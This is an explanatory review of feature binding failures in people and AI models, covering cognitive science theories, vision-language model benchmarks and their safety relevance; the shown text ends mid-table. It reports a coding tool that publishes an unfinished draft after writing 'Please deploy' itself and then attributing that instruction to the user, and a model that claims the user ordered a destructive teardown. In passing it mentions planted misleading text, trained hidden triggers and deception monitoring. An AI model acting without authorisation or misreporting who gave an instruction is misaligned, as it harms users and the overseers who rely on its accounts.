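# Feature binding failures as a source of unsafe errors in AI models

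## What binding is and how a binding failure differs from other errors

Binding means linking a property to the thing that has it. Cognitive scientists use the word for something the brain does whenever a person sees more than one object at once, and AI researchers have borrowed it for the same process in neural networks. Binding is necessary because a list of features doesn't specify which features belong to the same object. Suppose Scene A contains a red square and a blue circle, and Scene B contains a blue square and a red circle. Both scenes have the same four features (red, blue, square and circle), but they have no object in common.

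| Is it in the picture? | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | yes |
| Blue | yes | yes |
| Square | yes | yes |
| Circle | yes | yes |
| Red square | yes | no |
| Blue circle | yes | no |
| Blue square | no | yes |
| Red circle | no | yes |

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the top half of such a table the feature code and the bottom half the object code. Anyone who has the object code can work out the feature code, since a red square is both red and square. But the feature code is not enough to work out the object code. Two colours and two shapes allow four possible objects, and seven different collections of those objects contain all four features: Scene A, Scene B, the four ways of showing three objects, and all four objects together. Binding means knowing which of the seven is present. Adding more features to the list, such as "left"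 and "right", does not help, because the positions then need binding too.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of the problem to the neural-network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. The paper gives the example of a network with one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple with a green pear switches on the same four units as a green apple with a red pear. People also make this kind of error, which psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

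### The same problem in text, conversation and action

Binding errors can also occur in text. The abstract of *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the example "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." If the two jobs were swapped, the words would be the same but both statements would be false. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) says that a language model has to solve a binding problem whenever it reasons about two or more things of the same kind.

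Sometimes a model must bind a concept to a role, such as who is deceiving whom. In *A Bag of Concepts*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) compare "the model plans to deceive the user" with "the user plans to deceive the model". Both contain the concepts model, user, plan and deceive. Someone monitoring an AI system for deception needs to know which sentence is true, but can't determine this from a list of active concepts.

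In a conversation, the entities are speakers and the attributes are the things they said. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a file that contains the line "delete the old backups". If the assistant attributes that line to the user, it mistakes text in the file for an instruction. When an assistant takes actions, the entities are files, accounts and people. Suppose a user with two colleagues called Alex asks an assistant to email a salary letter to Alex Chen, and the assistant sends it to Alex Moreno. The assistant was right to send an email and attached the correct letter, but it chose the wrong recipient.

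An entity is anything that can have properties, and an attribute is one of those properties. A binding failure, or misbinding, is an error in which a model attaches an attribute in its input to the wrong entity. The answer "Laura is a nurse" is a misbinding because the nurse in the text is Greg.

### Where a model keeps its bindings

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a neural network that reads its input as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, cut each image into small patches and treat each patch much like a token. The network processes the row through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Tulu-2-13b, the model Feng and colleagues studied, has 40 layers with 5,120 activations per token in each, or about 200,000 per token in total.

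Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token and mixes in information accordingly. This is how the activations at "nurse" can come to contain information about Greg. Greff and colleagues blamed the binding problem on training, which largely fixes the routes information takes through a network. Attention loosens that restriction, because how strongly one token draws on another depends on the input.

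A model stores information partly in its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one input to the next, and partly in its activations, which are new for each input. One of Feng and Steinhardt's test passages requires both. In it, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to answer which city Bob lives in. The fact that Thailand's capital is Bangkok can come from the weights, but the link between this Bob and Thailand appears only in the passage, so it has to be in the activations.

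Researchers use two tools, probes and interventions, to look for this information in a model's activations. A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information, such as a country, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the larger model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention. They run the model on two different passages, copy the activations at one token from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes. If copying the activations at a country name changes where the model places Alice but not where it places Bob, those activations carry Alice's country.

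Such tools matter because a wrong answer does not prove that the model lost the pairing. Feng and colleagues used probes to read out each person's home and occupation in three situations that push a model towards wrong answers: text planted in the input to mislead it, a hidden trigger trained into it, and gender bias. The probes' readings were more faithful to the passage than the model's answers. So a model can represent Greg as the nurse and still answer "Laura" when asked who the nurse is. Judged by the output alone, this error looks like any other binding failure, but it would need a different repair.

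### Errors that look like binding failures

If the model answers that Laura is a dentist when nobody in the passage is, that is a hallucination, meaning content that the input does not support at all. In a misbinding, the wrong answer appears elsewhere in the input. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this difference. Each of its 524 images shows a row of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars, cups or umbrellas, and the colour of each object is recorded. If a model gives the wrong colour for a car, they count a misbinding when another car in the row has that colour and an "out-of-set" hallucination when none does. Six of the seven models they tested made more misbindings than out-of-set hallucinations.

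A model can also pick out the right car but misread its colour, calling a dark blue car black. If there happens to be a black car next to it, the scoring rule wrongly counts the misreading as a misbinding. Asking again with the neighbours removed can separate the two, because a misreading should persist and a binding failure should not. Xu and colleagues did roughly this, cropping each image to the target and rewording the question to fit. For LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, the share of answers that matched some other object in the row fell from 34% to 15%, so the neighbours did cause many of these errors. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share rose slightly, from 7% to 9%. A sliver of the next object can remain at the edge of a crop, but some of these answers are probably misreadings that happen to match a neighbour's colour. A match with another entity is therefore good evidence of misbinding,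 but not proof.

Guessing at an ambiguous request is a different error from a binding failure. "Send the notes to Alex" is ambiguous if the address book has two Alexes and nothing in the conversation favours either. A model that picks one should have asked instead. The obvious test is to show the same material to several careful people. If they disagree, or want to know which Alex, the request is ambiguous. If they all say Alex Chen, because the user mentioned the accounts team two lines earlier, and the model writes to Alex Moreno, that is a binding failure. Benchmark designers have to deal with ambiguity before they test any models. Xu and colleagues checked their images by hand and removed those with heavy occlusion, strong reflections, tiny objects or uncertain colours.

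The hardest alternative to rule out is a fault in the software around the model. In a chat product or coding tool, this software, often called a harness, stores the conversation, labels each message with its speaker and passes the labeled conversation to the model. If the harness mislabels a message, the model will name the wrong speaker even if it reads the labels correctly.

A case from the coding tool Claude Code shows how hard it can be to tell a model's binding failure from a fault in the harness, the software that runs the model. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking the tool for the five worst typos in a draft article. It found five, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "no that was your message!" In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer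 (2026) at first blames the harness, on the theory that it labels the model's internal messages as the user's. In an update to that post, Dwyer is less sure, because readers had reported similar mix-ups with other interfaces and other models. Some of these seemed to happen when a conversation was nearing the maximum length the model can take in, which would fit either a model with too much to keep track of or a harness that trims long conversations badly. The exact input the model received would settle the question. If "Please deploy" carried the user's label, the harness made the mistake, and if it carried the assistant's label, the model did.

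People can miss faults like this. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced some complaints about Claude Code being forgetful and repetitive to a single bug. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the software should have cleared old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept clearing it every turn, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

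Information can also reach the wrong person without any model making a mistake. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a 2023 bug in a software library that let some users see the titles of another user's chats. A better model would not have prevented this. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that in 2025 a bug in an AI feature of Asana, a service for managing work projects, exposed customers' data to other users.

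### When a binding failure is systematic, and when it is a safety problem

Any system makes occasional mistakes, so a few mix-ups are weak evidence of a systematic problem. A binding failure is systematic if it meets two conditions. First, someone can predict it from how similar two entities are, how close together they are, what position they occupy, or how many things the model has to track. Second, it happens more often than it would if the model guessed at random among the entities present.

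Random guessing is easy to mistake for a binding failure. If a text gives two people's jobs and a model picks between them at random, it will be wrong about half the time, and each wrong answer will be the other person's job, just as in a swap. With five people, each of the four wrong candidates should get about a quarter of the errors. The errors start to look systematic when one candidate that the researchers named in advance, such as the person with the most similar name, gets clearly more than a quarter.

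Xu and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 77% to 85% of misbindings took their answer from an object right next to the target. Picking one of the other objects at random would give about 60% over the whole benchmark, because most of the rows contain only three objects. Averaged over positions, the chance that a randomly chosen other object in a row of *n* is adjacent is 2/*n*, or two thirds for three objects and half for four. The observed rates are still higher than 60%, so nearness does seem to predict the errors. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. About a quarter of them take a form like "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", and a model that merely repeated "red" would be copying from a neighbour every time.

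Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones because they don't average out. Asking the same model again, or asking a second copy to check the first, may well produce the same wrong answer. An attacker who knows the pattern can also create the conditions that trigger the errors.

A binding failure is relevant to safety only if it affects an instruction, an action or a check on an AI system, and is hard to notice. A model that gets Laura's job wrong in a reading exercise meets neither condition. A case that Dwyer passes on from Reddit concerns who authorised a destructive action. The model wrote "Tear down the H100 too", about a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then claimed that the user had given the instruction.

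Misbindings are hard to notice because each part of the result is real. For example, an email sent to the wrong Alex arrives without an error message, whereas one sent to an invented address will probably bounce. Similarly, a program that checks only whether the objects and colours in an answer appear in the image will pass an answer that assigns a colour to the wrong car. Xu and colleagues suggest that misbinding could cause harm when a robot picks the wrong item or an assistant points a user to someone else's bag, but they present these as possible risks and did not measure any in use.

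An error can easily meet one test and fail the other. The colour mix-ups in *InstaBind-Lite* follow a pattern across thousands of questions, but none of them had consequences. In the "Please deploy" incident, the tool published an unfinished article, but the evidence is one user's report of a single case, with no count of how often the tool gets this right.

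## How cognitive science explains binding and its errors

Psychologists were measuring binding errors in people by the 1970s. They still disagree about the cause, which matters because each proposed cause would make the errors common under different conditions.

### Feature integration theory

The best-known account starts from a fact about the brain. Different groups of cells in the visual system respond to colour, orientation, movement and so on, and many of these cells sit in different areas. Something then has to put the pieces back together. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that attention does this, and that it works on one place at a time. The theory has three steps:

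1. The visual system registers all the features in view at once, automatically and without attention. Treisman later described this stage as a set of maps, such as one for red and one for vertical, plus a master map that shows where things are but not what they are.
2. Attention moves to one location on the master map.
3. The features at that location join into a single object, and attention moves on.

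For a scene with a red square and a blue circle, the maps register red, blue, square and circle after the first step. Red is joined to square only when attention reaches the place where both are.

Treisman and Gelade propose that the visual system also combines features that attention hasn't reached, partly by guesswork. This is their answer to the objection that nobody ever sees a colourless square. Expectations often make the guess a good one, so people are unlikely to see "a blue sun in a yellow sky". When expectations don't help, the pairing may be random, and the result can be an illusory conjunction.

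The first test was a search task. Six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. Every other letter shared either its colour or its shape with the target, so only the combination identified the target. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested people scanned each letter in about 60 milliseconds. The slope was a little under half as steep when the card contained a green T as when it didn't, roughly as expected if people check letters one by one and stop when they find the target. In the comparison task, the same people searched the same brown Ts and green Xs for either a blue letter or an S. When the target was there, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

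### Illusory conjunctions in the laboratory

Slow search shows that combinations of features are hard to find, but not that people see wrong combinations. *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) tested whether they do. The theory predicts these errors when a brief exposure, too many objects or a competing task stops attention from reaching each object in turn.

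In one experiment, people briefly saw three coloured letters in a row with a digit at each end. They had to report the digits first, which spread their attention across the row, and then the letters and their colours. They made conjunction errors at a rate of 39%, which is high but less than the simplest version of the theory predicts. There are six ways to assign three colours to three letters and only one is right, so random pairing would give an error rate of 83%. Even if people always attended to one of the letters, the other two would swap colours half the time. Either attention often reached more than one letter, or the features were not paired entirely at random.

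*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes a second task, which separated binding errors from ordinary misperception. People had to say whether a particular coloured letter, such as a red N, was present. Some displays contained both of its features on different letters, such as a green N, a red X and a blue S. Others contained only one of the features, such as a green N, a brown X and a blue S. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of the displays with both features and on 22% of the displays with one. The 22% can't be binding errors, because there was no red to attach to the N. Binding errors therefore account for only about 13 of the 35 percentage points, and well over half of the false reports on displays with both features probably had another cause, such as misreading a colour or guessing.

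Treisman and Schmidt tested whether attention was responsible by running one experiment with the digit task and another without it, both described in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020). With the digit task, people saw four coloured shapes and learned only afterwards which one to report. They wrongly gave it features of the other shapes more often than features that were absent from the display. Without the digit task, this excess disappeared. However, people in that version also knew in advance where the target would be, which made the task easier too, so removing the digits may not fully explain the difference.

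### The patient R.M.

Healthy people mostly make these errors under pressure, but R.M., a stroke patient described in UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, made them without it. He had a stroke in 1991, aged 54, and another some months later. Together they damaged both sides of his posterior parietal cortex, a brain region that helps people work out where things are. When researchers showed him a red X and a yellow O, he reported a yellow X. He described colours that kept shifting, or a colour "floating off to one side".

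Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman reported in 1995 that R.M. made these errors even in free viewing, without a brief flash or a second task. He also couldn't judge where objects were, either on the screen or relative to each other. Feature integration theory would predict both symptoms, since someone without a usable map of locations can't direct attention to a particular one. In a later experiment, R.M. saw two moving letters and often reported the shape of one with the motion of the other. He could get two features of a letter right and still get the third wrong, which suggests that an object's features do not all join in a single step.

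One patient with extensive damage is weak evidence on its own, but experiments on healthy people point to the same region. *The role of reentrant processes in feature binding* reports that magnetic stimulation over the right posterior parietal cortex increased illusory conjunctions, while stimulation over the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, did not.

### Object files

Attention could explain how features come together, but people also have to keep them together when an object moves or attention goes elsewhere. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992), in *The Reviewing of Object Files*, proposed that the visual system opens a temporary record for each object and stores the object's features in it. The record follows the object by its position and movement, regardless of what it looks like. In their example, a crowd keeps track of the same object in the sky while calling it a bird,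 then a plane, then Superman.

In one set of experiments, letters appeared briefly inside shapes and vanished, and then the empty shapes moved. People named a letter faster when it reappeared in the shape that had held it than when it reappeared in another shape. They had kept the letter linked to its shape as the shape moved.

If the visual system first decides what the objects are and then fills in their features, errors should be more common between things that look like parts of one object. Prinzmetal had already found this. He showed twelve people two lines of circles, with a vertical stroke in one circle and a horizontal stroke in another, and asked whether they saw a plus sign. The strokes were always the same distance apart, but were sometimes in the same line of circles and sometimes in different lines. People reported a plus that wasn't there on 22% of trials when the strokes were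 in the same line and 15% when they were in different lines. In displays whose strokes could not form a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. Five of the twelve remarked, unprompted, that they sometimes saw more than one plus or more than two strokes, although the experimenter had told them this never happened.

### Binding by synchronous firing

Neither theory explains how brain cells could record that red goes with square. In 1981, Christoph von der Malsburg suggested in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* that they could do it by timing. For a red square and a blue circle, the cells for red and square would fire together, then the cells for blue and circle, and the two pairs would keep alternating. The brain would need no special cell for red squares, and the same "red" cells could serve any red object.

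The scheme can keep only a limited number of objects separate, because each group needs its own time to fire within a cycle. Suppose the cycle repeats 40 times a second, so each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, and groups must fire at least 6 milliseconds apart to stay distinct. The brain could then keep four objects separate, and a fifth would risk sharing its timing with another object.

Gray, König, Engel and Singer found some support for binding by synchrony in 1989, in recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Cells that responded to different parts of the visual field fired more synchronously when one long bar swept across both parts than when two bars moved in opposite directions. Shadlen and Movshon objected in *Synchrony Unbound* (1999) that synchrony would at best mark the result of binding, and that some other process would still have to determine which cells belong together.

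### Tensor products, worked by hand

Smolensky, in a 1990 paper on what he called tensor product variable binding, showed how a network could store pairings with arithmetic alone. He distinguishes roles from the fillers that occupy them. In "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the people can be the roles and the jobs the fillers. Give each a vector, meaning a short list of numbers:

- Greg = (1, 0) and Laura = (0, 1)
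- nurse = (1, 2) and physicist = (2, 1)

The simplest way to store the two sentences is to add all four vectors, which gives (4, 4). But swapping the jobs also gives (4, 4), because the order of addition doesn't affect the total. The sum records which people and jobs appeared in the text, but not who has which job.

Smolensky's method multiplies each filler by its role before adding the products. Every number in the filler is multiplied by every number in the role, and the results go in a grid with one row for each number in the filler. Nurse times Greg gives the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Physicist times Laura gives (0, 2) and (0, 1). Adding the two grids gives (1, 2) and (2, 1), and this time swapping the jobs changes the result.

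| What is stored | Greg nurse, Laura physicist | Greg physicist, Laura nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Sum of products, top row | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Sum of products, bottom row | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

Multiplying each row by Greg's vector, number by number, and adding the products gives his job. With the original jobs, the top row gives 1×1 + 2×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which stands for nurse. Laura's vector gives (2, 1), which stands for physicist.

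This works perfectly because Greg's and Laura's vectors are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives zero. If we make Laura's vector more like Greg's by changing it to (0.6, 0.8), the same calculation gives 0.6. The stored grid becomes (2.2, 1.6) and (2.6, 0.8), and retrieving Greg's job gives (2.2, 2.6), which is the nurse vector plus 0.6 times the physicist vector.

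Greg's answer is still slightly closer to nurse. The second number is larger by 1 in the vector for nurse, and the first is larger by 1 in the vector for physicist. In Greg's answer the second number is larger by only 0.4, so noise that adds 0.5 to the first number would make the answer closer to physicist. A third person can cause the same error without any noise. If Maria is also a physicist and has the vector (0.6, −0.8), Greg's answer becomes (3.4, 3.2), which is closer to physicist.

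Overlap need not cause errors if the reading vector can correct for it. With only Greg and the new Laura, reading with (1, −0.75) instead of Greg's own vector cancels Laura's contribution and recovers nurse exactly. Once Maria is added, no vector can cancel both women while still reading Greg's job, because lists of two numbers allow only two independent roles. Longer lists allow more roles but need much larger grids. Binding a role of 1,000 numbers to a filler of 1,000 numbers takes a grid of a million.

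### Why reusing parts causes interference

A system could avoid this problem by giving every combination its own code, such as one unit for red squares and another for blue squares. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) calls this a conjunctive code and contrasts it with a compositional code, which represents red the same way in every red object. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, a conjunctive code needs 1,000 units, while a compositional code needs 30. A compositional code can also represent new combinations. Someone who knows "purple" and "teapot" can recognise a purple teapot at once, whereas the purple-teapot unit in a conjunctive code would still be untrained.

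Frankland, Webb and Cohen argued in 2021 that these advantages have a drawback. If two objects need the same "red" representation at the same moment, the system can lose track of which object it is describing. Processing the objects one at a time avoids the conflict but is slower. On this view, the limit on how much people can take in at a glance is a side effect of a code that generalises well, and people get around it by attending to things in turn.

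Binding errors should depend less on the number of objects than on which features they share. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) measured this by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X and a green triangle share a colour, and the green triangle and a yellow triangle share a shape. Without reliable binding, an observer might mistakenly report a yellow X. Two scenes with ten objects each can contain very different numbers of triplets, and Campbell and colleagues used this difference to test vision-language models.

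The argument explains why a brain might tolerate binding errors, but it doesn't prove that human errors arise this way. A person could have a compositional code and still misbind for another reason, such as poor peripheral vision.

### Swap errors in memory

Binding can also fail after the objects have disappeared. Treisman and Gelade suggested that features might "float free" again as a memory faded, and Bays, Catalao and Husain measured something similar in 2009. Participants saw a few coloured squares. After a short delay, a marker showed where one square had been, and participants picked its colour from a colour wheel.

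The researchers treated each response as coming from one of three sources:

probability of a response = T × (spread around the target's colour) + N × (average spread around the other squares' colours) + G × (all colours equally likely)

T, N and G add up to 1. N is the rate of swap errors, in which people report the colour of a different square. Zhang and Luck (2008) had no N term in their earlier analysis, so they counted swaps as guesses and concluded that people remembered a few squares well and the rest not at all. Bays and colleagues found that many of these apparent guesses clustered around the colours of other squares, so people had often remembered a colour but not its location. Xu and colleagues distinguish misbindings from out-of-set hallucinations in much the same way.

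Schneegans and Bays (2017) later traced swaps to uncertainty about the property people use to find the item. If the marker shows a place, the wrong colour most likely comes from a square near that place. The tensor product example fails in the same way, because Greg's job becomes uncertain when Laura's vector is close to his.

Some swaps happen because a person selects the wrong object, even though they bound its features correctly. For example, someone may remember two squares perfectly but retrieve the wrong one. Zivony and Eimer (2024), in *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*, tried to distinguish these selection errors from binding errors by asking for two features. People watched a rapid stream of characters and reported the colour and identity of a target. They often made binding errors, but when they named the wrong character, they were also more likely to report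 that character's colour. In those cases, they had probably selected the wrong object and bound its features correctly.

### Forgetting where information came from

People also lose track of who said something, or whether anyone did. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the standard account in their 1993 review *Source Monitoring*: memories do not usually include a label naming their source, so people infer it from what the memory is like. A memory with a lot of sight and sound probably comes from a real event, while one that includes the effort of thinking something up probably comes from one's own mind. People also check whether the source is plausible, for instance whether a particular friend would say such a thing.

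The method usually works but goes wrong when two sources resemble each other, when people were distracted at the time, or when they judge in a hurry. They may credit a remark to the wrong friend, believe they locked a door when they only meant to, or present someone else's idea as their own. In the misinformation effect, witnesses to an event later read a false detail about it and remember seeing that detail.

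Johnson and colleagues also found that when people wrongly believed they had met a new word earlier in an experiment, they tended to attribute it to another person rather than to themselves. This makes sense if people recognise their own ideas by the effort of producing them, because a word with no trace of effort would seem to have come from someone else. Claude Code made a similar-looking error in Dwyer's session when it attributed its own "Please deploy" to the user. But a language model receives labels for its speakers, so the human explanation may not apply.

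### Does attention really do the binding?

Critics have challenged several parts of feature integration theory, starting with the idea that people can detect a feature without locating it. Treisman and Gelade had found that people who got a target's location wrong could often still name the target. They were right 68% and 75% of the time in two experiments where guessing would give 50%. Johnston and Pashler pointed out in 1990 that people could do this by elimination. If one of two possible targets is easier to spot, someone who sees neither can guess that it was the harder one. When Johnston and Pashler made the targets equally hard to spot, let people answer that there was no target and provided better landmarks, people who did not know the target's location identified it at a rate close to chance. That suggests that features carry information about their location from the start.

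The evidence on divided attention has problems too. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, noted that the original comparison had changed exposure time, delay before the report and uncertainty about location along with attention. After removing these differences, they found more conjunction errors than feature errors both with and without the digit task.

Henderson and McClelland got mixed results. Their participants saw one digit and one coloured letter on each side of the centre of gaze, and had to report the digits before the target letter. To allow for guessing, the researchers compared how often people gave the target the other letter's colour with how often they gave it a colour that was not on the screen. They found illusory conjunctions between letters on opposite sides. But the position of the other letter hardly mattered, whereas both letters should have to be between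 the digits if attention spreads over that area and features mix inside it. Errors were common when the target was right beside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. Henderson and McClelland suggest that attending to a digit casts a kind of shadow over the space beside it, and that colours from elsewhere can intrude on a letter in the shadow.

They also tested whether people saw the letters correctly and then mixed them up in memory while reporting the digits. The errors disappeared when people reported the letter first. But when they learned which to report first only after the display had gone, reporting the letter first reduced the errors without eliminating them. Memory seems to explain some of the errors but not all.

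### Crowding and the edge of vision

Crowding may be a simpler explanation for many illusory conjunctions. Away from the centre of gaze, objects that are close together interfere with each other, so a letter that is easy to read on its own becomes a jumble when other letters surround it. *Demystifying visual awareness* (Rosenholtz, 2020) argues that peripheral vision keeps a useful summary of each region but loses some of the detail about how its parts fit together. If so, the information about which features belong together is lost before attention can act on it. To explain perceptual failures that this loss doesn't account for, the paper proposes that all visual tasks are also subject to a limit on how complex a decision the visual system can make.

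Henderson and McClelland agree that crowding could explain most of the published cases. In those cases, the letters were close together, and the errors continued when people had plenty of time and no second task. Crowding can't explain errors between objects on opposite sides of the visual field, which are rarer and usually need a brief display and a competing task. Only these distant errors bear on feature integration theory. R.M.'s errors in free viewing are also hard to explain by crowding alone, since he could move his eyes.

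### Is there a binding problem at all?

In *The Feature-Binding Problem Is an Ill-Posed Problem* (2012), Di Lollo raised a broader objection, arguing that the problem arises only if the brain first separates objects into features. But research on the visual system has found many cells that respond to several features at once, such as a colour and an orientation at the same place. Di Lollo proposed that perception instead depends on signals that travel back from higher visual areas to lower ones and test a first guess against the input. *Feature Binding and Object Perception* makes a related philosophical argument that a theory of object awareness does not have to solve a feature-binding problem.

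Wolfe replied in the same year, in *The Binding Problem Lives On*, that binding is still a problem. People still find it hard to search for some combinations of features, and they still report combinations that aren't there. A cell that codes a combination at one small spot does not solve the problem, because later stages of vision draw on much larger areas, where the link between those features can still be lost. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* cites research by Reynolds and Desimone in which the number of possible wrong combinations rises steeply with the number of objects in the area a cell responds to.

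Di Lollo's objection is strongest against the claim that the brain always separates features and always needs attention to rejoin them. It is weaker against the idea that a system can detect which features are present but pair them incorrectly. Such errors can happen whatever the cells are like, and this is the sense of binding that applies to an artificial network.

The Psychonomic Society's *It all comes down to objects* raises a narrower objection. If attention binds features that share a location, the theory needs to specify whether "location" means an object's position on the retina, which changes with every eye movement, or its position in the room, which does not.

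### When each theory predicts errors

| Account | Errors should be more common when | Errors should be less common when |
|---|---|---|
| Feature integration | time is short or another task takes attention | people attend to each object in turn |
| Object files | two objects look like parts of one group, or their paths are hard to follow | each object is clearly separate |
| Synchronous firing | there are more objects than distinct firing times | there are few objects |
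| Tensor products | the roles have similar codes | the roles are orthogonal, or the reader corrects for overlap |
| Reuse and interference | objects processed together share features | objects share few features, or the system takes them one by one |
| Crowding | objects are close together and away from the centre of gaze | people look straight at the object |
| Swap errors in memory | items are similar on the property used to find them | that property is distinctive |
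| Source monitoring | sources are alike or the judgement is hasty | people take time to check the source |

Many of these predictions coincide in an ordinary cluttered scene, where more objects sit closer together and share more features. To separate them, researchers have to change one condition at a time. If the number of objects stays the same but more of them share features, Frankland, Webb and Cohen's account predicts more errors, while a simple limit on firing times predicts no change. Extra viewing time should help if limited attention causes the errors, but if crowding causes them, it should help little unless people move their eyes.

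Results on the effect of distance between items have been less consistent. Treisman and Schmidt found no effect when the digit task spread attention over the whole display, which fits the idea of free-floating features. Most later experiments found more errors between close neighbours, as crowding would predict.

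## How often vision-language models give an object another object's property

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues gave vision-language models a version of the search task that Treisman and Gelade had given people. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. These were leading models from 2023 and 2024, but their makers have since replaced them several times.

In the easy version of the task, the model had to say whether a picture of red circles also contained a green circle. In the hard version, the picture contained red Ls and green Ts, and the model had to look for a green L, which differed from the other objects only in its combination of colour and shape. Each picture had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half the pictures had a target, so guessing would be right half the time. All four models answered the easy version perfectly, even with 50 distractors. In the hard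 version, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse as the number grew. Both versions used the same numbers of objects, so the number of objects alone can't explain the difference.

The same models also counted the objects in pictures containing 1 to 20 objects. They were very accurate up to five objects and much less accurate from six upwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues take this as a sign that similar objects interfere with each other. But miscounting objects is different from giving one object another's property, since swapping the colours of two objects changes nothing when every object is a red circle.

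### Feature triplets

A third task tests binding more directly. The models had to list every object in a scene of 8 to 15 objects, and Campbell and colleagues predicted that errors would rise with the number of feature triplets.

In the triplet of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, the green triangle has the same color as the X and the same shape as the yellow triangle. A model that mixes up the objects' properties can report a yellow X. If a yellow circle replaces the yellow triangle, the three objects are no longer a triplet, because no two of them share a shape.

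The models made the most errors in the scenes with the most triplets, which points to interference between objects that share features. If the models were guessing the pairings, they would make fewer errors when objects shared features. Suppose a model detects two greens, one yellow, one X and two triangles among three objects, and pairs the colors and shapes at random. It will wrongly give the yellow to the X one time in three. If the three objects share no features, only one of the six possible pairings is right, so it will make an error five times in six. Haputhanthri and colleagues later found a matching pattern inside a newer model, whose attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

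The errors Campbell and colleagues counted may not all be binding failures. They scored each answer by the number of changes needed to turn the model's list of objects into the correct one, so missing objects and misread colours also counted as errors. Scenes with many triplets also contain fewer different colours and shapes, so a model that loses track of similar objects would make more errors in those scenes even if it never gave one object another's property.

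### Newer models on the search task

Other researchers have since repeated the basic result. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, asked models which quarter of a picture contained a target digit. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, however many distractors there were, up to 99. When only the combination of colour and shape distinguished the target, such as a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased.

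Stronger models have mostly overcome this limit, at least in moderately crowded pictures. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested whether six model configurations could tell if a picture of red Ls and black Ts also contained a red T. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each right on 49 of 50 pictures (98%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% when it had to answer immediately and 98% when it could reason first.

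Wick's results also raise doubt about whether the older models' errors were illusory conjunctions. A model that attached the red of an L to a black T would report a red T that wasn't there, but there were almost no false reports of this kind. Nearly all the errors were misses, which means that GPT-4o reached 50% by answering "no" to almost every crowded picture. It seems to have defaulted to "no" rather than combined the features wrongly.

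Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, found something similar when they showed the same pictures to 1,250 people and three small Google models. The conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. In the hardest searches, with up to 256 objects, the models were wrong 40% to 50% of the time. But in crowded pictures they tended to answer "present" every time with one mix of distractors and "absent" every time with another. The models also missed about half the targets when looking for a plain yellow square among 255 textured yellow ones, which doesn't require combining features.

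A wrong "present" could therefore be an illusory conjunction or a default answer, and a miss is hard to interpret as a binding error. A better test is to ask the model for the property itself, because a wrong answer can then show which object the property came from.

### Colours in a row of similar objects

*InstaBind-Lite*, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from pictures of similar objects in a row, works this way. Its 9,580 questions take four forms:

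- "What color is the leftmost car?" (1,773 questions)
- "Where is the red car?" (1,773 questions)
- "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" (2,488 questions)
- "Is the middle car red?" (3,546 questions)

The table shows two kinds of error as percentages of all questions, including those the model got right. A misbinding is a wrong answer that matches another object in the row, and an out-of-set answer matches no object in the row.

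| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Out-of-set | Share of misbindings from an adjacent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 7.9 | 78.7 |
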